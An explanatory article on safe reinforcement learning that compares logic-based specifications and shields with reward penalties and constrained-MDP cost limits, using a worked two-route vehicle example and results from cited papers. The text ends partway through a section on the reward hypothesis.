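# Formal logic and reward penalties as ways to specify safety constraints in reinforcement learning

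## How a learning agent is told what is unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that scored well. Engineers use this method to train robots, game players, driving software and language models. Some errors, such as collisions, can be harmful, and the field of safe reinforcement learning deals with this problem.

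A designer can mark an outcome as unsafe in two broad ways. One is to subtract from the agent's reward whenever the outcome happens. The other is to write a rule in formal logic, such as "the vehicle never crashes", and use it to check, block or reweight the agent's actions. It is hard to say how much the two differ, partly because the word "constraint" has several meanings.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

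At each step, the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation. For a delivery drone, this might be its position, battery level and the wind. The agent picks an action, then receives a reward and observes a new state. One run from start to finish is called an episode. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

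Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) define this by five items: the states, the actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

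The agent's aim is a high return, which is the total reward of an episode with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The action with the highest immediate reward may not give the highest return. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that relays a wireless signal to people on the ground. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a high reward now, but the battery is low, and the drone may fail its mission if it stays. Flying off to recharge lowers the next reward but may raise the return. Discounting shrinks future losses as well as gains. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 points twenty steps from now counts for only about 12 points today.

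Many of the methods in this field learn by policy gradients. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters, and at the start its choices are close to random. The agent runs some episodes by drawing actions from the policy. For each action taken, the algorithm computes which small change to the parameters would have made that action more probable, and multiplies the change by a score for how well things went afterwards. It then adds up these changes and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. Actions that led to a high return become more likely, those that led to a low return become less likely, and the cycle repeats with the new policy. With this procedure, the agent can learn that an action is bad only by taking it, usually many times.

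### The event, the constraint and its enforcement

Suppose a designer wants no crashes. The designer must first define the unsafe event, which means specifying what counts as a crash in terms the software can detect. The designer then states the constraint, which sets how much of the event is acceptable and over what period. Enforcement, meaning whatever mechanism makes the agent comply, is separate from both.

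*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture by Alechina and Logan, uses an example from earlier work on shields. An agent opens and closes the intake valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Because rapid switching wears out the valve, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A single reading of the water level is enough to detect a breach of the first rule, but detecting a breach of the second requires a record of the valve's position over time.

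Both rules are easy to write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The water-level rule becomes G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100), where G means "at every moment from now on" and ∧ means "and". The formula doesn't specify how to enforce the rule. The designer could deduct points each time the tank runs dry, or have a separate component watch the agent and step in. Alechina and Logan list three ways the component could do this: replace an unsafe action with a safe one, move the unsafe action to a nearby point in the set of safe actions, or offer the agent only safe actions.

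Surveys of the field tend to sort methods by how they enforce safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide safe reinforcement learning into shaping the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions as the agent runs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat formulating the problem and choosing an algorithm as separate steps, and they criticize earlier surveys for looking almost only at algorithms.

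Logic is a language for stating constraints, while a penalty both states a constraint and enforces it, because losing points discourages the agent from crashing. If a shield built from a formula does better than a penalty, the reason could be the formula or the shield's blocking of unsafe actions. Telling which requires varying the two separately.

### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

A safety requirement can apply only to the final policy or also to every policy the agent tries during learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, noted that an algorithm that maximises reward is not guaranteed to be safe during learning or afterwards. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning that satisfies a temporal-logic specification in both phases. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the stricter requirement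 without logic, counting learning as safe when every policy selected for execution keeps its expected cost under a fixed limit.

Many algorithms offer weaker guarantees. According to Wachi and colleagues, one large class is designed to meet the safety requirement only after learning has converged, and merely encourages safety before then. Whether that is good enough depends on where the learning happens. A crash in a simulator wastes some computing time. An agent that learns from a fixed set of old records cannot crash during training, because it takes no actions.

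Two small experiments show that a penalty alone may not keep an agent safe during training. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to ram it, with a negative reward for each safety violation. The agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions, and its reward ended up close to that of the shielded agent. But it collided many times before then, while the shielded agent never did. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes an agent that crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. A larger penalty might have changed that, but the experiment used only one value.

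### Two routes

A small example makes it easier to compare ways of stating a constraint. A delivery vehicle makes one choice at the start of each trip, between a short route and a long one. The short route gives a reward of 10 with a 1% chance of a crash, and the long route gives a reward of 8 with no chance of a crash. The vehicle receives the 10 even if it crashes, so a crash affects the return only if the designer includes it in the reward. Each trip is one episode with one reward, so discounting has no effect.

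Since a policy can be random, let p be the probability that the vehicle takes the short route. The expected return is 8 + 2p and the chance of a crash is 0.01p. An agent that maximizes only expected return will settle on p = 1, because 10 is more than 8, and will crash about once in a hundred trips. A vehicle that always takes the short route has a 37% chance of finishing a hundred trips without a crash, and until its first crash, its experience contains no evidence that the route is dangerous.

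The designer would like the vehicle not to crash, and can express this wish in at least four ways.

| Form | What the designer writes | Number the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Maximise the expected value of: reward − K × number of crashes | K, in points of reward |
| Cost limit | Maximise expected reward, with an expected number of crashes per trip of at most d | d, in crashes per trip |
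| Temporal-logic formula | G ¬crash ("at every moment, no crash") | None in the formula |
| Probability bound | Maximise expected reward, with a probability of any crash on a trip of at most δ | δ, a probability |

For these two routes, the cost limit and the probability bound are equivalent. A vehicle crashes at most once per trip, so the expected number of crashes and the probability of a crash are both 0.01p. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses the general form of this identity to rewrite the probability of entering an unsafe state as an expected total cost.

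The expected number of unsafe events and the probability of at least one can differ when the event can repeat. If a vehicle keeps driving after each scrape, and has ten scrapes on one trip in a hundred and none on the rest, the expected number of scrapes is 0.1 per trip, but the probability of any scrape is only 0.01. Wachi and colleagues state that, in general, the probability of at least one unsafe moment never exceeds the expected number of such moments. Capping the expected number therefore caps the probability too, but the expected number may still be high when only the probability is capped. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a suitable cost limit can guarantee the probability bound, although the two formulations are not equivalent.

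A limit on an expected value does not guarantee that any particular trip will be safe. A policy can meet a limit of d = 0.01 expected crashes per trip and still have a trip that ends in a crash, which counts as 1, a hundred times the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes the same limitation in its own guarantee.

The formula G ¬crash contains no number and is either true or false of a single trip. But the designer has to judge a policy, and a policy that sometimes takes the short route will satisfy the formula on most trips and violate it on a few, so the designer also sets a minimum probability with which the policy must satisfy it. A threshold of 1 requires certainty, but the designer can choose a lower one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this, defining a specification as a formula and a minimum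 probability. Pranger and Könighofer's software also takes a safety formula and a risk threshold, which is 0.05 in their sample code. Combining G ¬crash with a minimum probability of 1 − δ gives the last row of the table.

### "Logic-based rather than numerical"

Probabilistic logic shields use logical rules and uncertain sensor readings to make an agent's riskier actions less likely. Their inventors, writing for general readers in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (October 2023), said that they define safety "using a logic-based approach rather than a numerical one". Wachi and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing the constraints in their survey as numerical and separating them from constraints in formal languages such as temporal logic.

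Taken literally, the claim does not fit the method. One rule in the same article states that if there is an obstacle in front and the agent accelerates, a crash follows with probability 0.9. The article defines safety as one minus the probability of a crash, which is the same kind of figure it criticizes in its opening, where it complains that a phrase like "99 out of 100 journeys are safe" only makes people wonder about the remaining journey. In the technical paper, Yang and colleagues call safety "a matter of degree and risk" and include a coefficient, α, that lets the designer set how much weight safety has in learning.

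A more generous reading is that the numbers are of different kinds. The 0.9 is an estimate about traffic, and someone could collect a few thousand cases of cars accelerating towards obstacles and find that it should be 0.7. A penalty of K points is a weight that has meaning only relative to the other rewards. If the two routes earned 20 and 16 points instead of 10 and 8, K would have to double to keep the same balance, but d, δ and the formula could stay the same. Bista's sample reward for the relay drone has four such weights, for service, energy, collisions and broken constraints, and Bista warns that the learned policy may violate the constraints if the safety penalties are too weak.

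Logic also helps define the unsafe event, which no threshold can do. The valve rule takes one line of temporal logic, and a designer who prefers penalties still has to write a detector for the same three-second pattern before deducting any points. On this reading, a designer needs both a formula to define a violation and a number to set how much violation to tolerate.

The matter isn't settled, however, because α sets how strongly the learning process pushes towards safety as against reward, much as K does in a penalty, and is not an estimate about traffic. Probabilistic logic shields thus contain both estimates and a setting for the balance between safety and reward, and it isn't obvious which of them accounts for the method's results. The AIhub article reports that the method beat an agent with no safety objective and an agent with a traditional shield, but neither of those agents loses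 points for crashing.

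## Reward penalties for unsafe outcomes

With a reward penalty of K points per unsafe event, the agent tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected return − K × expected number of unsafe events

The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same, so the method works with any standard software. This helps explain why it is so common. The designer still has to choose K, and a poor choice can leave the penalty with no effect.

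### How large the penalty must be

In the two-route example, where p is the probability of taking the short route, the vehicle now maximises

8 + 2p − 0.01pK = 8 + p(2 − 0.01K)

If K is below 200, the bracket is positive, so the best choice is p = 1 and the vehicle always takes the short route. If K is above 200, the best choice is p = 0 and the vehicle never crashes. At exactly 200, the routes are worth the same and any mixture of them is equally good. With any penalty below 200, even 150 points against a reward of 10, the fully trained vehicle therefore crashes as often as it would with no penalty.

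The same reasoning covers any choice between a riskier option and a safer one. A penalty changes the choice only if

K > (gain in task reward from the riskier option) ÷ (added probability of failure)

| Short route pays | Long route pays | Crash risk on the short route | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 in 100 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
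| 10 | 8 | 1 in a billion | 2 billion |

Suppose the designer sets K = 500 for the first row, and a year later customers start paying extra for speed, so that the short route earns 20. With K unchanged, the retrained vehicle now crashes on one trip in a hundred. The designer's goal of no crashes is the same in every row of the table, but the penalty needed to achieve it changes. Less intuitively, the safer road in the third row needs a heavier penalty. A penalty counts in proportion to how often the agent incurs it, so a rarer crash needs a larger penalty to outweigh the same 2 points.

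The penalty can be defended if K represents how many points the designer would give up to avoid one crash. With K = 150, a hundred short trips that gain 200 points and lose one vehicle are worthwhile. If crashes only dent a bumper and K comes from the repair bill, the agent is right to take the short route, and right to change its choice when the rewards change. The problem arises when the designer has no such trade-off in mind and picks K only to make the crashes stop.

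In that case the designer needs a penalty that is large enough whatever the task pays. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived one for tasks in which each episode ends at either a goal or an unsafe state:

K = (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) × D ÷ C

D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a largest difference in that chance across all starting states, and C is the smallest of these values over all pairs. The formula is a worst-case version of the threshold above, dividing the largest conceivable gain by the smallest difference in risk. For the two routes, it gives (10 − 8) × 1 ÷ 0.01 = 200.

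An agent that is still learning knows neither D nor C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues had their agent estimate the numerator from its own predictions of future reward. They set C to 1, which is correct only if each action has a single possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the penalty starts too low. The agent finds the right penalty by entering unsafe states, because it then predicts less future reward and the penalty rises.

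They also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 points in a small grid world. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a quarter of its moves were random. With small penalties, the agent ended up in the lava. With large ones, it learned to avoid the lava but took longer to learn, which is a drawback of choosing an enormous K.

### The argument from rare accidents

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued that no penalty is adequate when accidents are very rare. Their example is a car learning to overtake. An episode without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and one with an accident scores −K. The probability of an accident in an episode is q.

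A penalty of K for an accident that happens with probability q lowers the average score by qK. If qK is much smaller than 1, the car may score higher by overtaking recklessly and completing more manoeuvres. To keep the accident probability down to about q, the designer must therefore make K much larger than 1/q, which is the threshold from the table for a gain of about one point.

A penalty of that size makes the returns very noisy. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is roughly qK², which is more than 1/q once K exceeds 1/q. Policy-gradient methods multiply each update by the return, so the updates are noisy too. The agent also goes through 1/q episodes on average before it has an accident, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that learns from the average score needs at least that many.

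They suggest a target accident probability of q = 10⁻⁹ per episode. Suppose the designer sets the accident penalty K at ten times 1/q, or 10¹⁰ points. Accidents then lower the average score by 10 points, which is enough to discourage recklessness. The variance is about 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, which gives a standard deviation of about 316,000 points, while the best and worst accident-free manoeuvres differ by only 2 points. On average, the first accident comes after a billion episodes. An episode of the merging manoeuvre, the paper's test case, lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion episodes would take nearly 800 years of driving.

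A standard way to reduce noise in the returns is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, and learn from the difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the agent would have to estimate the baseline from the same rare, extremely large values. They recommend enforcing safety entirely outside the learned policy. The learned policy sets the car's goals, and a planner that does not learn picks a trajectory that obeys hard constraints.

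A larger penalty K makes the dangerous route easier to recognise, even though it makes returns noisier, but it does not shorten the wait for the first crash. With K = 300 in the two-route example, the short route is worth 7 points on average and the long route 8, but crashes make returns on the short route vary by about 30. For the 1-point gap to be twice the standard error, the vehicle needs about 3,600 trips on the short route, with about 36 crashes among them. With K = 2,000, returns vary by about 200, but the gap grows to 18 points, and about 490 trips are enough. The noise still makes it harder for the agent to learn to drive well, because a single crash swamps the small differences in reward it learns from.

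The agent also has to wait longer for evidence as it improves. An untrained policy crashes often, so it has many accidents to learn from. Once training has cut the accident rate to one in a million episodes, the agent needs about a million episodes, on average, to see another accident that could help it improve further.

### Near misses and staged accidents

The argument depends on the designer penalising only accidents, but near misses are far more common. If one short trip in five includes a near miss, a penalty of just over 10 points per near miss is enough to make the vehicle choose the long route (2 ÷ 0.2 = 10), and the vehicle will have its first near miss within about five trips.

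In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) tested a graded penalty on simulated wheeled robots. They wrote rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". When a rule covers the robot's situation, the program draws random states from the same region and runs the policy on each. The penalty is the share of those states in which the policy would choose the forbidden action, so the robot can lose points for what it would have done in nearby states, even if it hits nothing. After a collision that no rule covers, the program adds a new rule for the surrounding region.

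The trained robots were then tested in a setting they had not seen before. Robots trained with no penalty reached 10.0 goals on average, with a collision cost of 52.0. An ordinary penalty for each collision reduced the cost to 25.5 and the goals to 6.4. The graded penalty did better than the ordinary one on both measures, with a cost of 17.9 and 7.7 goals. This supports the idea that a richer signal helps, but these robots still collided often, so the experiment provides little evidence about accidents that happen once in a billion episodes. The designers also had to specify in formal logic which actions were dangerous where, a task that a plain penalty was supposed to spare them.

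A penalty for near misses also changes the agent's objective. It works to the extent that near misses and crashes are correlated. A vehicle can learn to keep its distance from other traffic and still crash on ice without a near miss beforehand, or it can give up a useful manoeuvre that looks dangerous but never causes harm.

Designers can also stage dangerous situations in a simulator far more often than they occur on the road. Suppose accidents happen in one in 100 simulated episodes instead of one in a billion. To keep the average correct, the designer multiplies the score of each staged accident by 10⁻⁷, so a penalty of 10¹⁰ points becomes 1,000. Accidents still lower the average by 10 points, but their contribution to the variance drops from 10¹¹ to about 10⁴, and the agent has its first accident after about a hundred episodes.

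Staging rare situations in a simulator avoids the minimum of 1/q episodes, which applies only to an agent that meets accidents at their natural rate. But the designer must then know how often each staged situation occurs in real traffic. If the estimate is ten times too low, the penalty is in effect ten times too small. The simulator must also contain the kinds of accident that will happen, including those that nobody has thought of.

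### Why a finite penalty can be enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, under their assumptions, there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe. These policies also perform the task as well as the best policy that never fails.

The theorem covers deterministic systems, where the state and action fully determine the next state. The agent must start somewhere from which it can avoid failure forever, and rewards must be bounded. A state is doomed if failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The theorem assumes that an agent in a doomed state will fail within some fixed number of steps, T.

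The proof compares the values of doomed and safe states, where a state's value is the best return the agent can get from it. In a doomed state, the agent will incur the penalty within T steps, whatever it does. Discounting shrinks the penalty, but never to less than γᵀ times its size, so the value of every doomed state falls without limit as K grows. In a safe state, the agent can always follow a policy that never fails and so never incurs the penalty, which keeps the state's value above a certain level however large K is. Once K is large enough, entering a doomed state is always worse than staying safe, so an optimal agent never does it. Raising K further does not change the agent's behaviour, because it already avoids the penalty.

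One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing points. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, and then it breaks. Without a penalty for breaking, it scores higher by falling. For a 1-metre shelf, a robot speed of 0.2 metres per second, a one-second fall and a discount that shrinks future rewards by about 63% per second, their formula puts the threshold for the penalty at about 4.4 points. If the fall takes five seconds, the threshold is about 295. Discounting shrinks the penalty much more over the longer fall, so the penalty has to be larger to deter the robot at the edge.

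*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a parallel result for an agent that stays in the failed state and loses C points at every step from then on. Comparing the best possible run that ends in failure with the worst possible safe run shows how large C must be:

C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H is the longest delay between an unsafe action and failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 7 if failure can take 20 steps, and about 193 if it can take 50.

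The reward for the task matters as much as the delay. Massiani and colleagues also computed thresholds for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned a point only for reaching its proper orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When it was rewarded for being near the right distance at any speed, a common shortcut in reward design, it could earn points before failing, and the penalty had to reach 111. With a reward that discouraged high speeds and use of the thruster, the penalty had to reach 136. So an engineer can sometimes improve safety more by removing rewards that lead towards failure than by raising the penalty.

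The theorem is compatible with the argument about rare accidents because Massiani and colleagues describe the best policy, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an agent that must learn from a limited number of episodes. In a system without chance, a fatal action is fatal every time, so the added probability of failure is 1 and the agent needs to see the result only once. In a system with chance, that probability can be arbitrarily small. The two-route example involves chance, but one route has no risk, so any penalty above the threshold still gives the best safe choice. With a crash risk of one in a billion, the threshold is finite, at 2 billion, but the vehicle would still need about a billion short trips to have its first crash.

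The theorem also requires the agent to find an optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough when a neural network approximates the policy or the values, as in most current work.

### When every choice carries some risk

On a real road, no route is entirely safe. Suppose the long route still gives a reward of 8 but has a crash risk of 0.1%, and the vehicle can also drive it at walking pace, for a reward of 1 and a crash risk of 0.09%. The short route gives a reward of 10 with a crash risk of 1%, as before.

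A penalty just above 222 (2 ÷ 0.009) makes the vehicle switch from the short route to the long one, which it takes at normal speed. Above 70,000 (7 ÷ 0.0001), it starts to crawl, giving up 7 points on every trip to avoid one crash in 10,000 trips. As K grows, reducing the probability of a crash comes to outweigh everything else, and the agent will give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in such cases and suggest a limit on the risk instead.

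Nangue Tasse and colleagues adopt this extreme by defining a policy as safe only if it minimizes the probability of failure. They report that their agents became very risk-averse. Their penalty also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, and they note that a designer may want to distinguish between breaking a vase and hitting a baby. They propose weighting unsafe states differently, but the designer would then have to choose numbers by hand again.

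### Agents that keep some randomness

Many popular algorithms give the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that the earlier theorem does not hold exactly with this bonus. The best policy then gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. A larger penalty only brings the probability of a fatal action closer to zero.

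In the two-route example with temperature t, the best probability of taking the short route is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((0.01K − 2)/t))

With t = 1 and K = 300, which is well above the old threshold, the vehicle still takes the short route on 27% of its trips. With K = 1,000 the share falls to 0.03%, but if the designer then raises the temperature to 5, it rises to 17%. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, so a designer who changes a setting that seems unrelated to safety may have to retune K.

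A simple remedy is to switch off the randomness after training and always take the most probable action. That action is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. In the example, it is the long route for any K above 200. This does not make training safer, because the agent is still choosing at random then.

Massiani and colleagues also found a benefit in the bonus. Near a danger, the agent has fewer safe actions to choose from and earns less of the bonus, so it learns to keep its distance. They trained a simulated pendulum with a penalty of 90 and a one-legged hopping robot with a penalty of 500, then disturbed their movements. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances. However, the hopping robot moved more slowly, and in some training runs it learned to stand still.

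### Smooth and exact penalties

Some designers accept a little risk and want to penalise only the excess over a limit. Suppose the limit is two crashes per 1,000 trips. The penalty can be proportional to the excess, or to its square:

exact penalty = K × excess

smooth penalty = ½K × excess²

Both penalties are zero when the crash rate is within the limit. With the exact penalty and any K above 200, the two-route vehicle does best by taking the short route on 20% of its trips, which results in exactly two crashes per 1,000. With the smooth penalty, the best policy always exceeds the limit by 200/K, so the vehicle has three crashes per 1,000 trips at K = 200,000 and 2.1 at K = 2,000,000. This happens because a squared penalty grows very slowly just above the limit, so a small violation always gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

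The same difference appears whenever the limit reduces the reward the agent can get. A smooth penalty then matches the original limit only as K goes to infinity, while an exact penalty can match it at a finite K. But the exact penalty has a kink at the limit, so its effect on policy updates jumps from zero to full strength as soon as the crash rate passes the limit, which can make learning unstable. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) also warn in *CSPO* that the large values of K the exact penalty relies on can amplify errors in the agent's estimates.

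A theorem in *SafeRL-Kit* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) implies that, for an exact penalty, K must be at least the return the agent would gain for each unit of a slight relaxation in the limit. For the two routes, this minimum is 200 points per crash, the same as the threshold for a plain penalty, and it depends on the task in the same way.

In their driving simulations, the exact penalty was easy to tune. Violations persisted if K was too small, but above a certain value the learning curves were almost identical, and they recommend any K above 5. On a task with a speed limit, their agent broke the limit on 2% of steps, compared with 6% and 7% for two methods that adjust the penalty weight during training. An agent without constraints speeds at almost every step of this task, so there were many violations to learn from, and the results might not hold for rare accidents.

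Penalising the excess also creates a statistical problem that a fixed deduction per crash does not. Suppose the limit is one crash per 100 trips, and a vehicle that always takes the short route meets it exactly. If the algorithm evaluates the policy on batches of 100 trips, about 26% of the batches will contain two or more crashes, and the penalty will push the policy away from the short route. Batches with no crashes do not push it back, so on average the algorithm changes a policy that already meets the limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) discusses this kind of bias and lists remedies from earlier work, such as drawing extra samples for each update or averaging the estimates over many updates.

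Penalties remain difficult to tune. Belouadah and colleagues compared a dozen algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. IPO, whose penalty rises steeply as the cost nears the limit, ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks. EPO, which uses a separate neural network to set the penalty, stayed within the limit on eight tasks, but its cost on the five walking, running and swimming tasks was only between 11 and 19, well below the limit. It also earned less reward on eight of the nine tasks than the researchers' own method, which combines a smooth penalty with a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it learns.

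## Limits on expected cost, and whether a penalty can replace them

A designer may know how many crashes are tolerable without knowing how many points a crash is worth. With a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer can state the tolerance directly. A CMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a cost function c(s, a) that counts unsafe events and a limit d on their total. The agent looks for the policy that solves

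maximise expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own limit.

OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, with the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a CMDP, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate instead of the fine, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

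In the accompanying technical report, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. They also expect cost functions to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A cost for hitting a person is relevant whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. They acknowledge the objection that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can leave the agent unsafe.

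### How the multiplier finds the price of a crash

The Lagrangian method is a common way to solve a CMDP. It moves the limit into the objective with a weight λ, called the multiplier:

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

Training then repeats three steps.

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy, recording rewards and costs separately.
2. Update the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm, as if the reward at each step were r − λc.
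3. Replace λ with λ + η × (average cost − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.

The multiplier therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. Like the penalty K, it is measured in points per crash.

Suppose the designer of the two-route vehicle allows crashes on at most 0.5% of trips. If the vehicle takes the short route with probability p, its crash rate is 0.01p, so p can be at most 0.5. The expected return, 8 + 2p, grows with p, so the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 9. Always taking the long route earns only 8, and always taking the short route breaks the limit.

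Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 2,000, and the vehicle fully relearns its best route after every update. It begins on the short route, where the crash rate is 0.005 above the limit, so λ rises by 10 per update. After 20 updates, λ is 200 and the routes are worth the same. If the vehicle stays on the short route once more, λ reaches 210 and the vehicle switches to the long route. The crash rate is now 0.005 below the limit, so λ falls back to 200 and the vehicle returns to the short route. It then keeps alternating between the two. If the designer saves these alternating policies and picks one at random for each trip, the result is the 50–50 mixture, with its return of 9. Keeping only the last policy gives one route or the other, depending on when training stopped.

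If the short route later gives a reward of 20, λ rises automatically to about 1,200 while d stays at 0.005. The method also works better with small batches than a penalty on the excess does. At p = 0.5, about 61% of batches of 100 trips contain no crash and lower λ, while the other 39% raise it, some by more than one step, so the changes cancel out on average. However, the vehicle takes the short route throughout the first 20 updates, so the method does not keep it within the limit during training.

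Practical algorithms change the policy a little at a time, so the result depends on how fast the policy changes relative to the multiplier. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, simulated a problem much like that of the two routes, where an agent must take the less rewarding of two actions at least half the time. When the multiplier changed faster than the policy, the policy oscillated for a while and then settled at taking each action half the time. When the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. Szepesvári wrote that almost all papers that use two speeds make the policy the faster one, although nobody appeared to have published a complete analysis of the case where the multiplier is faster.

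### The argument that no fixed reward is enough

Without the limit, no penalty K makes the 50–50 policy the only best choice. At K = 200, which is near where λ ends up, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including always taking the short route, which crashes twice as often as the limit allows. At any other K, the best policy is to always take the same route.

Szepesvári calls the mistaken shortcut "the scalarization fallacy". The argument against it has two premises:

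1. In some constrained problems, every optimal policy is random.
2. Every problem with a single fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state.
3. Therefore, in the problems of premise 1, no fixed reward has only constrained optima as its best policies.

The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins equally often, so knowing how the opponent plays gives no reason to randomise. Yet a player who always plays rock will lose as soon as the opponent adapts. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves the general case. For any reward that depends only on the current step, each state has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those actions. If a 50–50 policy between two actions is optimal, both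 must be in the set, so always taking the same one is optimal too.

Premise 1 is true of the two routes only when the limit is above zero and below 1%. At 1% or more, the vehicle can always take the short route. At zero, it must always take the long route, and any penalty above 200 has the same effect. More generally, a zero limit rules out every action that could lead to a cost, leaving an ordinary problem with fewer actions, which has a deterministic optimum. Many safety rules are meant as zero-tolerance rules, so the argument does not apply to them. Even with a positive limit, little randomness is needed. Szepesvári cites a theorem that a problem with n limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states.

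The Lagrangian method has a different problem when the limit is zero. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit on Safety Gym tasks from the usual 25 to 0 and found that the Lagrangian agents no longer earned a reasonable reward, which it attributed to unstable training. The update rule may be one cause, because average cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall.

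Some designers will not accept a random policy, and Szepesvári concedes that a decision made by the roll of a die is hard to justify in fields such as autonomous driving. But a penalty can still fail when only deterministic policies are allowed. Suppose there is also a middle route with a reward of 8.5 and a 0.4% crash risk. With a limit of 0.5%, it is the best deterministic choice. It scores higher than the long route only if K is below 125, and higher than the short route only if K is above 250, so no penalty makes the vehicle choose it. The designer could add a bonus for the middle route, but would already have to know that it was the best choice. This is hard to work out in larger problems. Szepesvári shows that checking whether a deterministic policy exists that meets a set of limits is at least as hard as finding a loop through a network that visits every point exactly once, a famously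 difficult problem.

Premise 2 holds when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent maximises only expected return. An entropy bonus changes the objective, and K = 200 then makes the 50–50 policy the only optimal policy at any temperature. For a limit of 0.2%, the right penalty is about 339 at temperature 1 and about 893 at temperature 5. A fixed penalty can therefore single out the constrained optimum here, but only if the designer tunes it to the limit, the task and the temperature.

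This conclusion applies only to fixed rewards. The Lagrangian method also gives the agent a single reward at each step, r − λc, but λ changes during training. Szepesvári shows why this can work with algorithms that improve the policy in small steps, even though solving the problem once with the best λ does not. Training with a single reward is therefore still possible, but the designer cannot always choose that reward in advance.

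### What a single reward can express

This dispute is part of a wider one about the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If the hypothesis is true, a separate cost limit should never be necessary.

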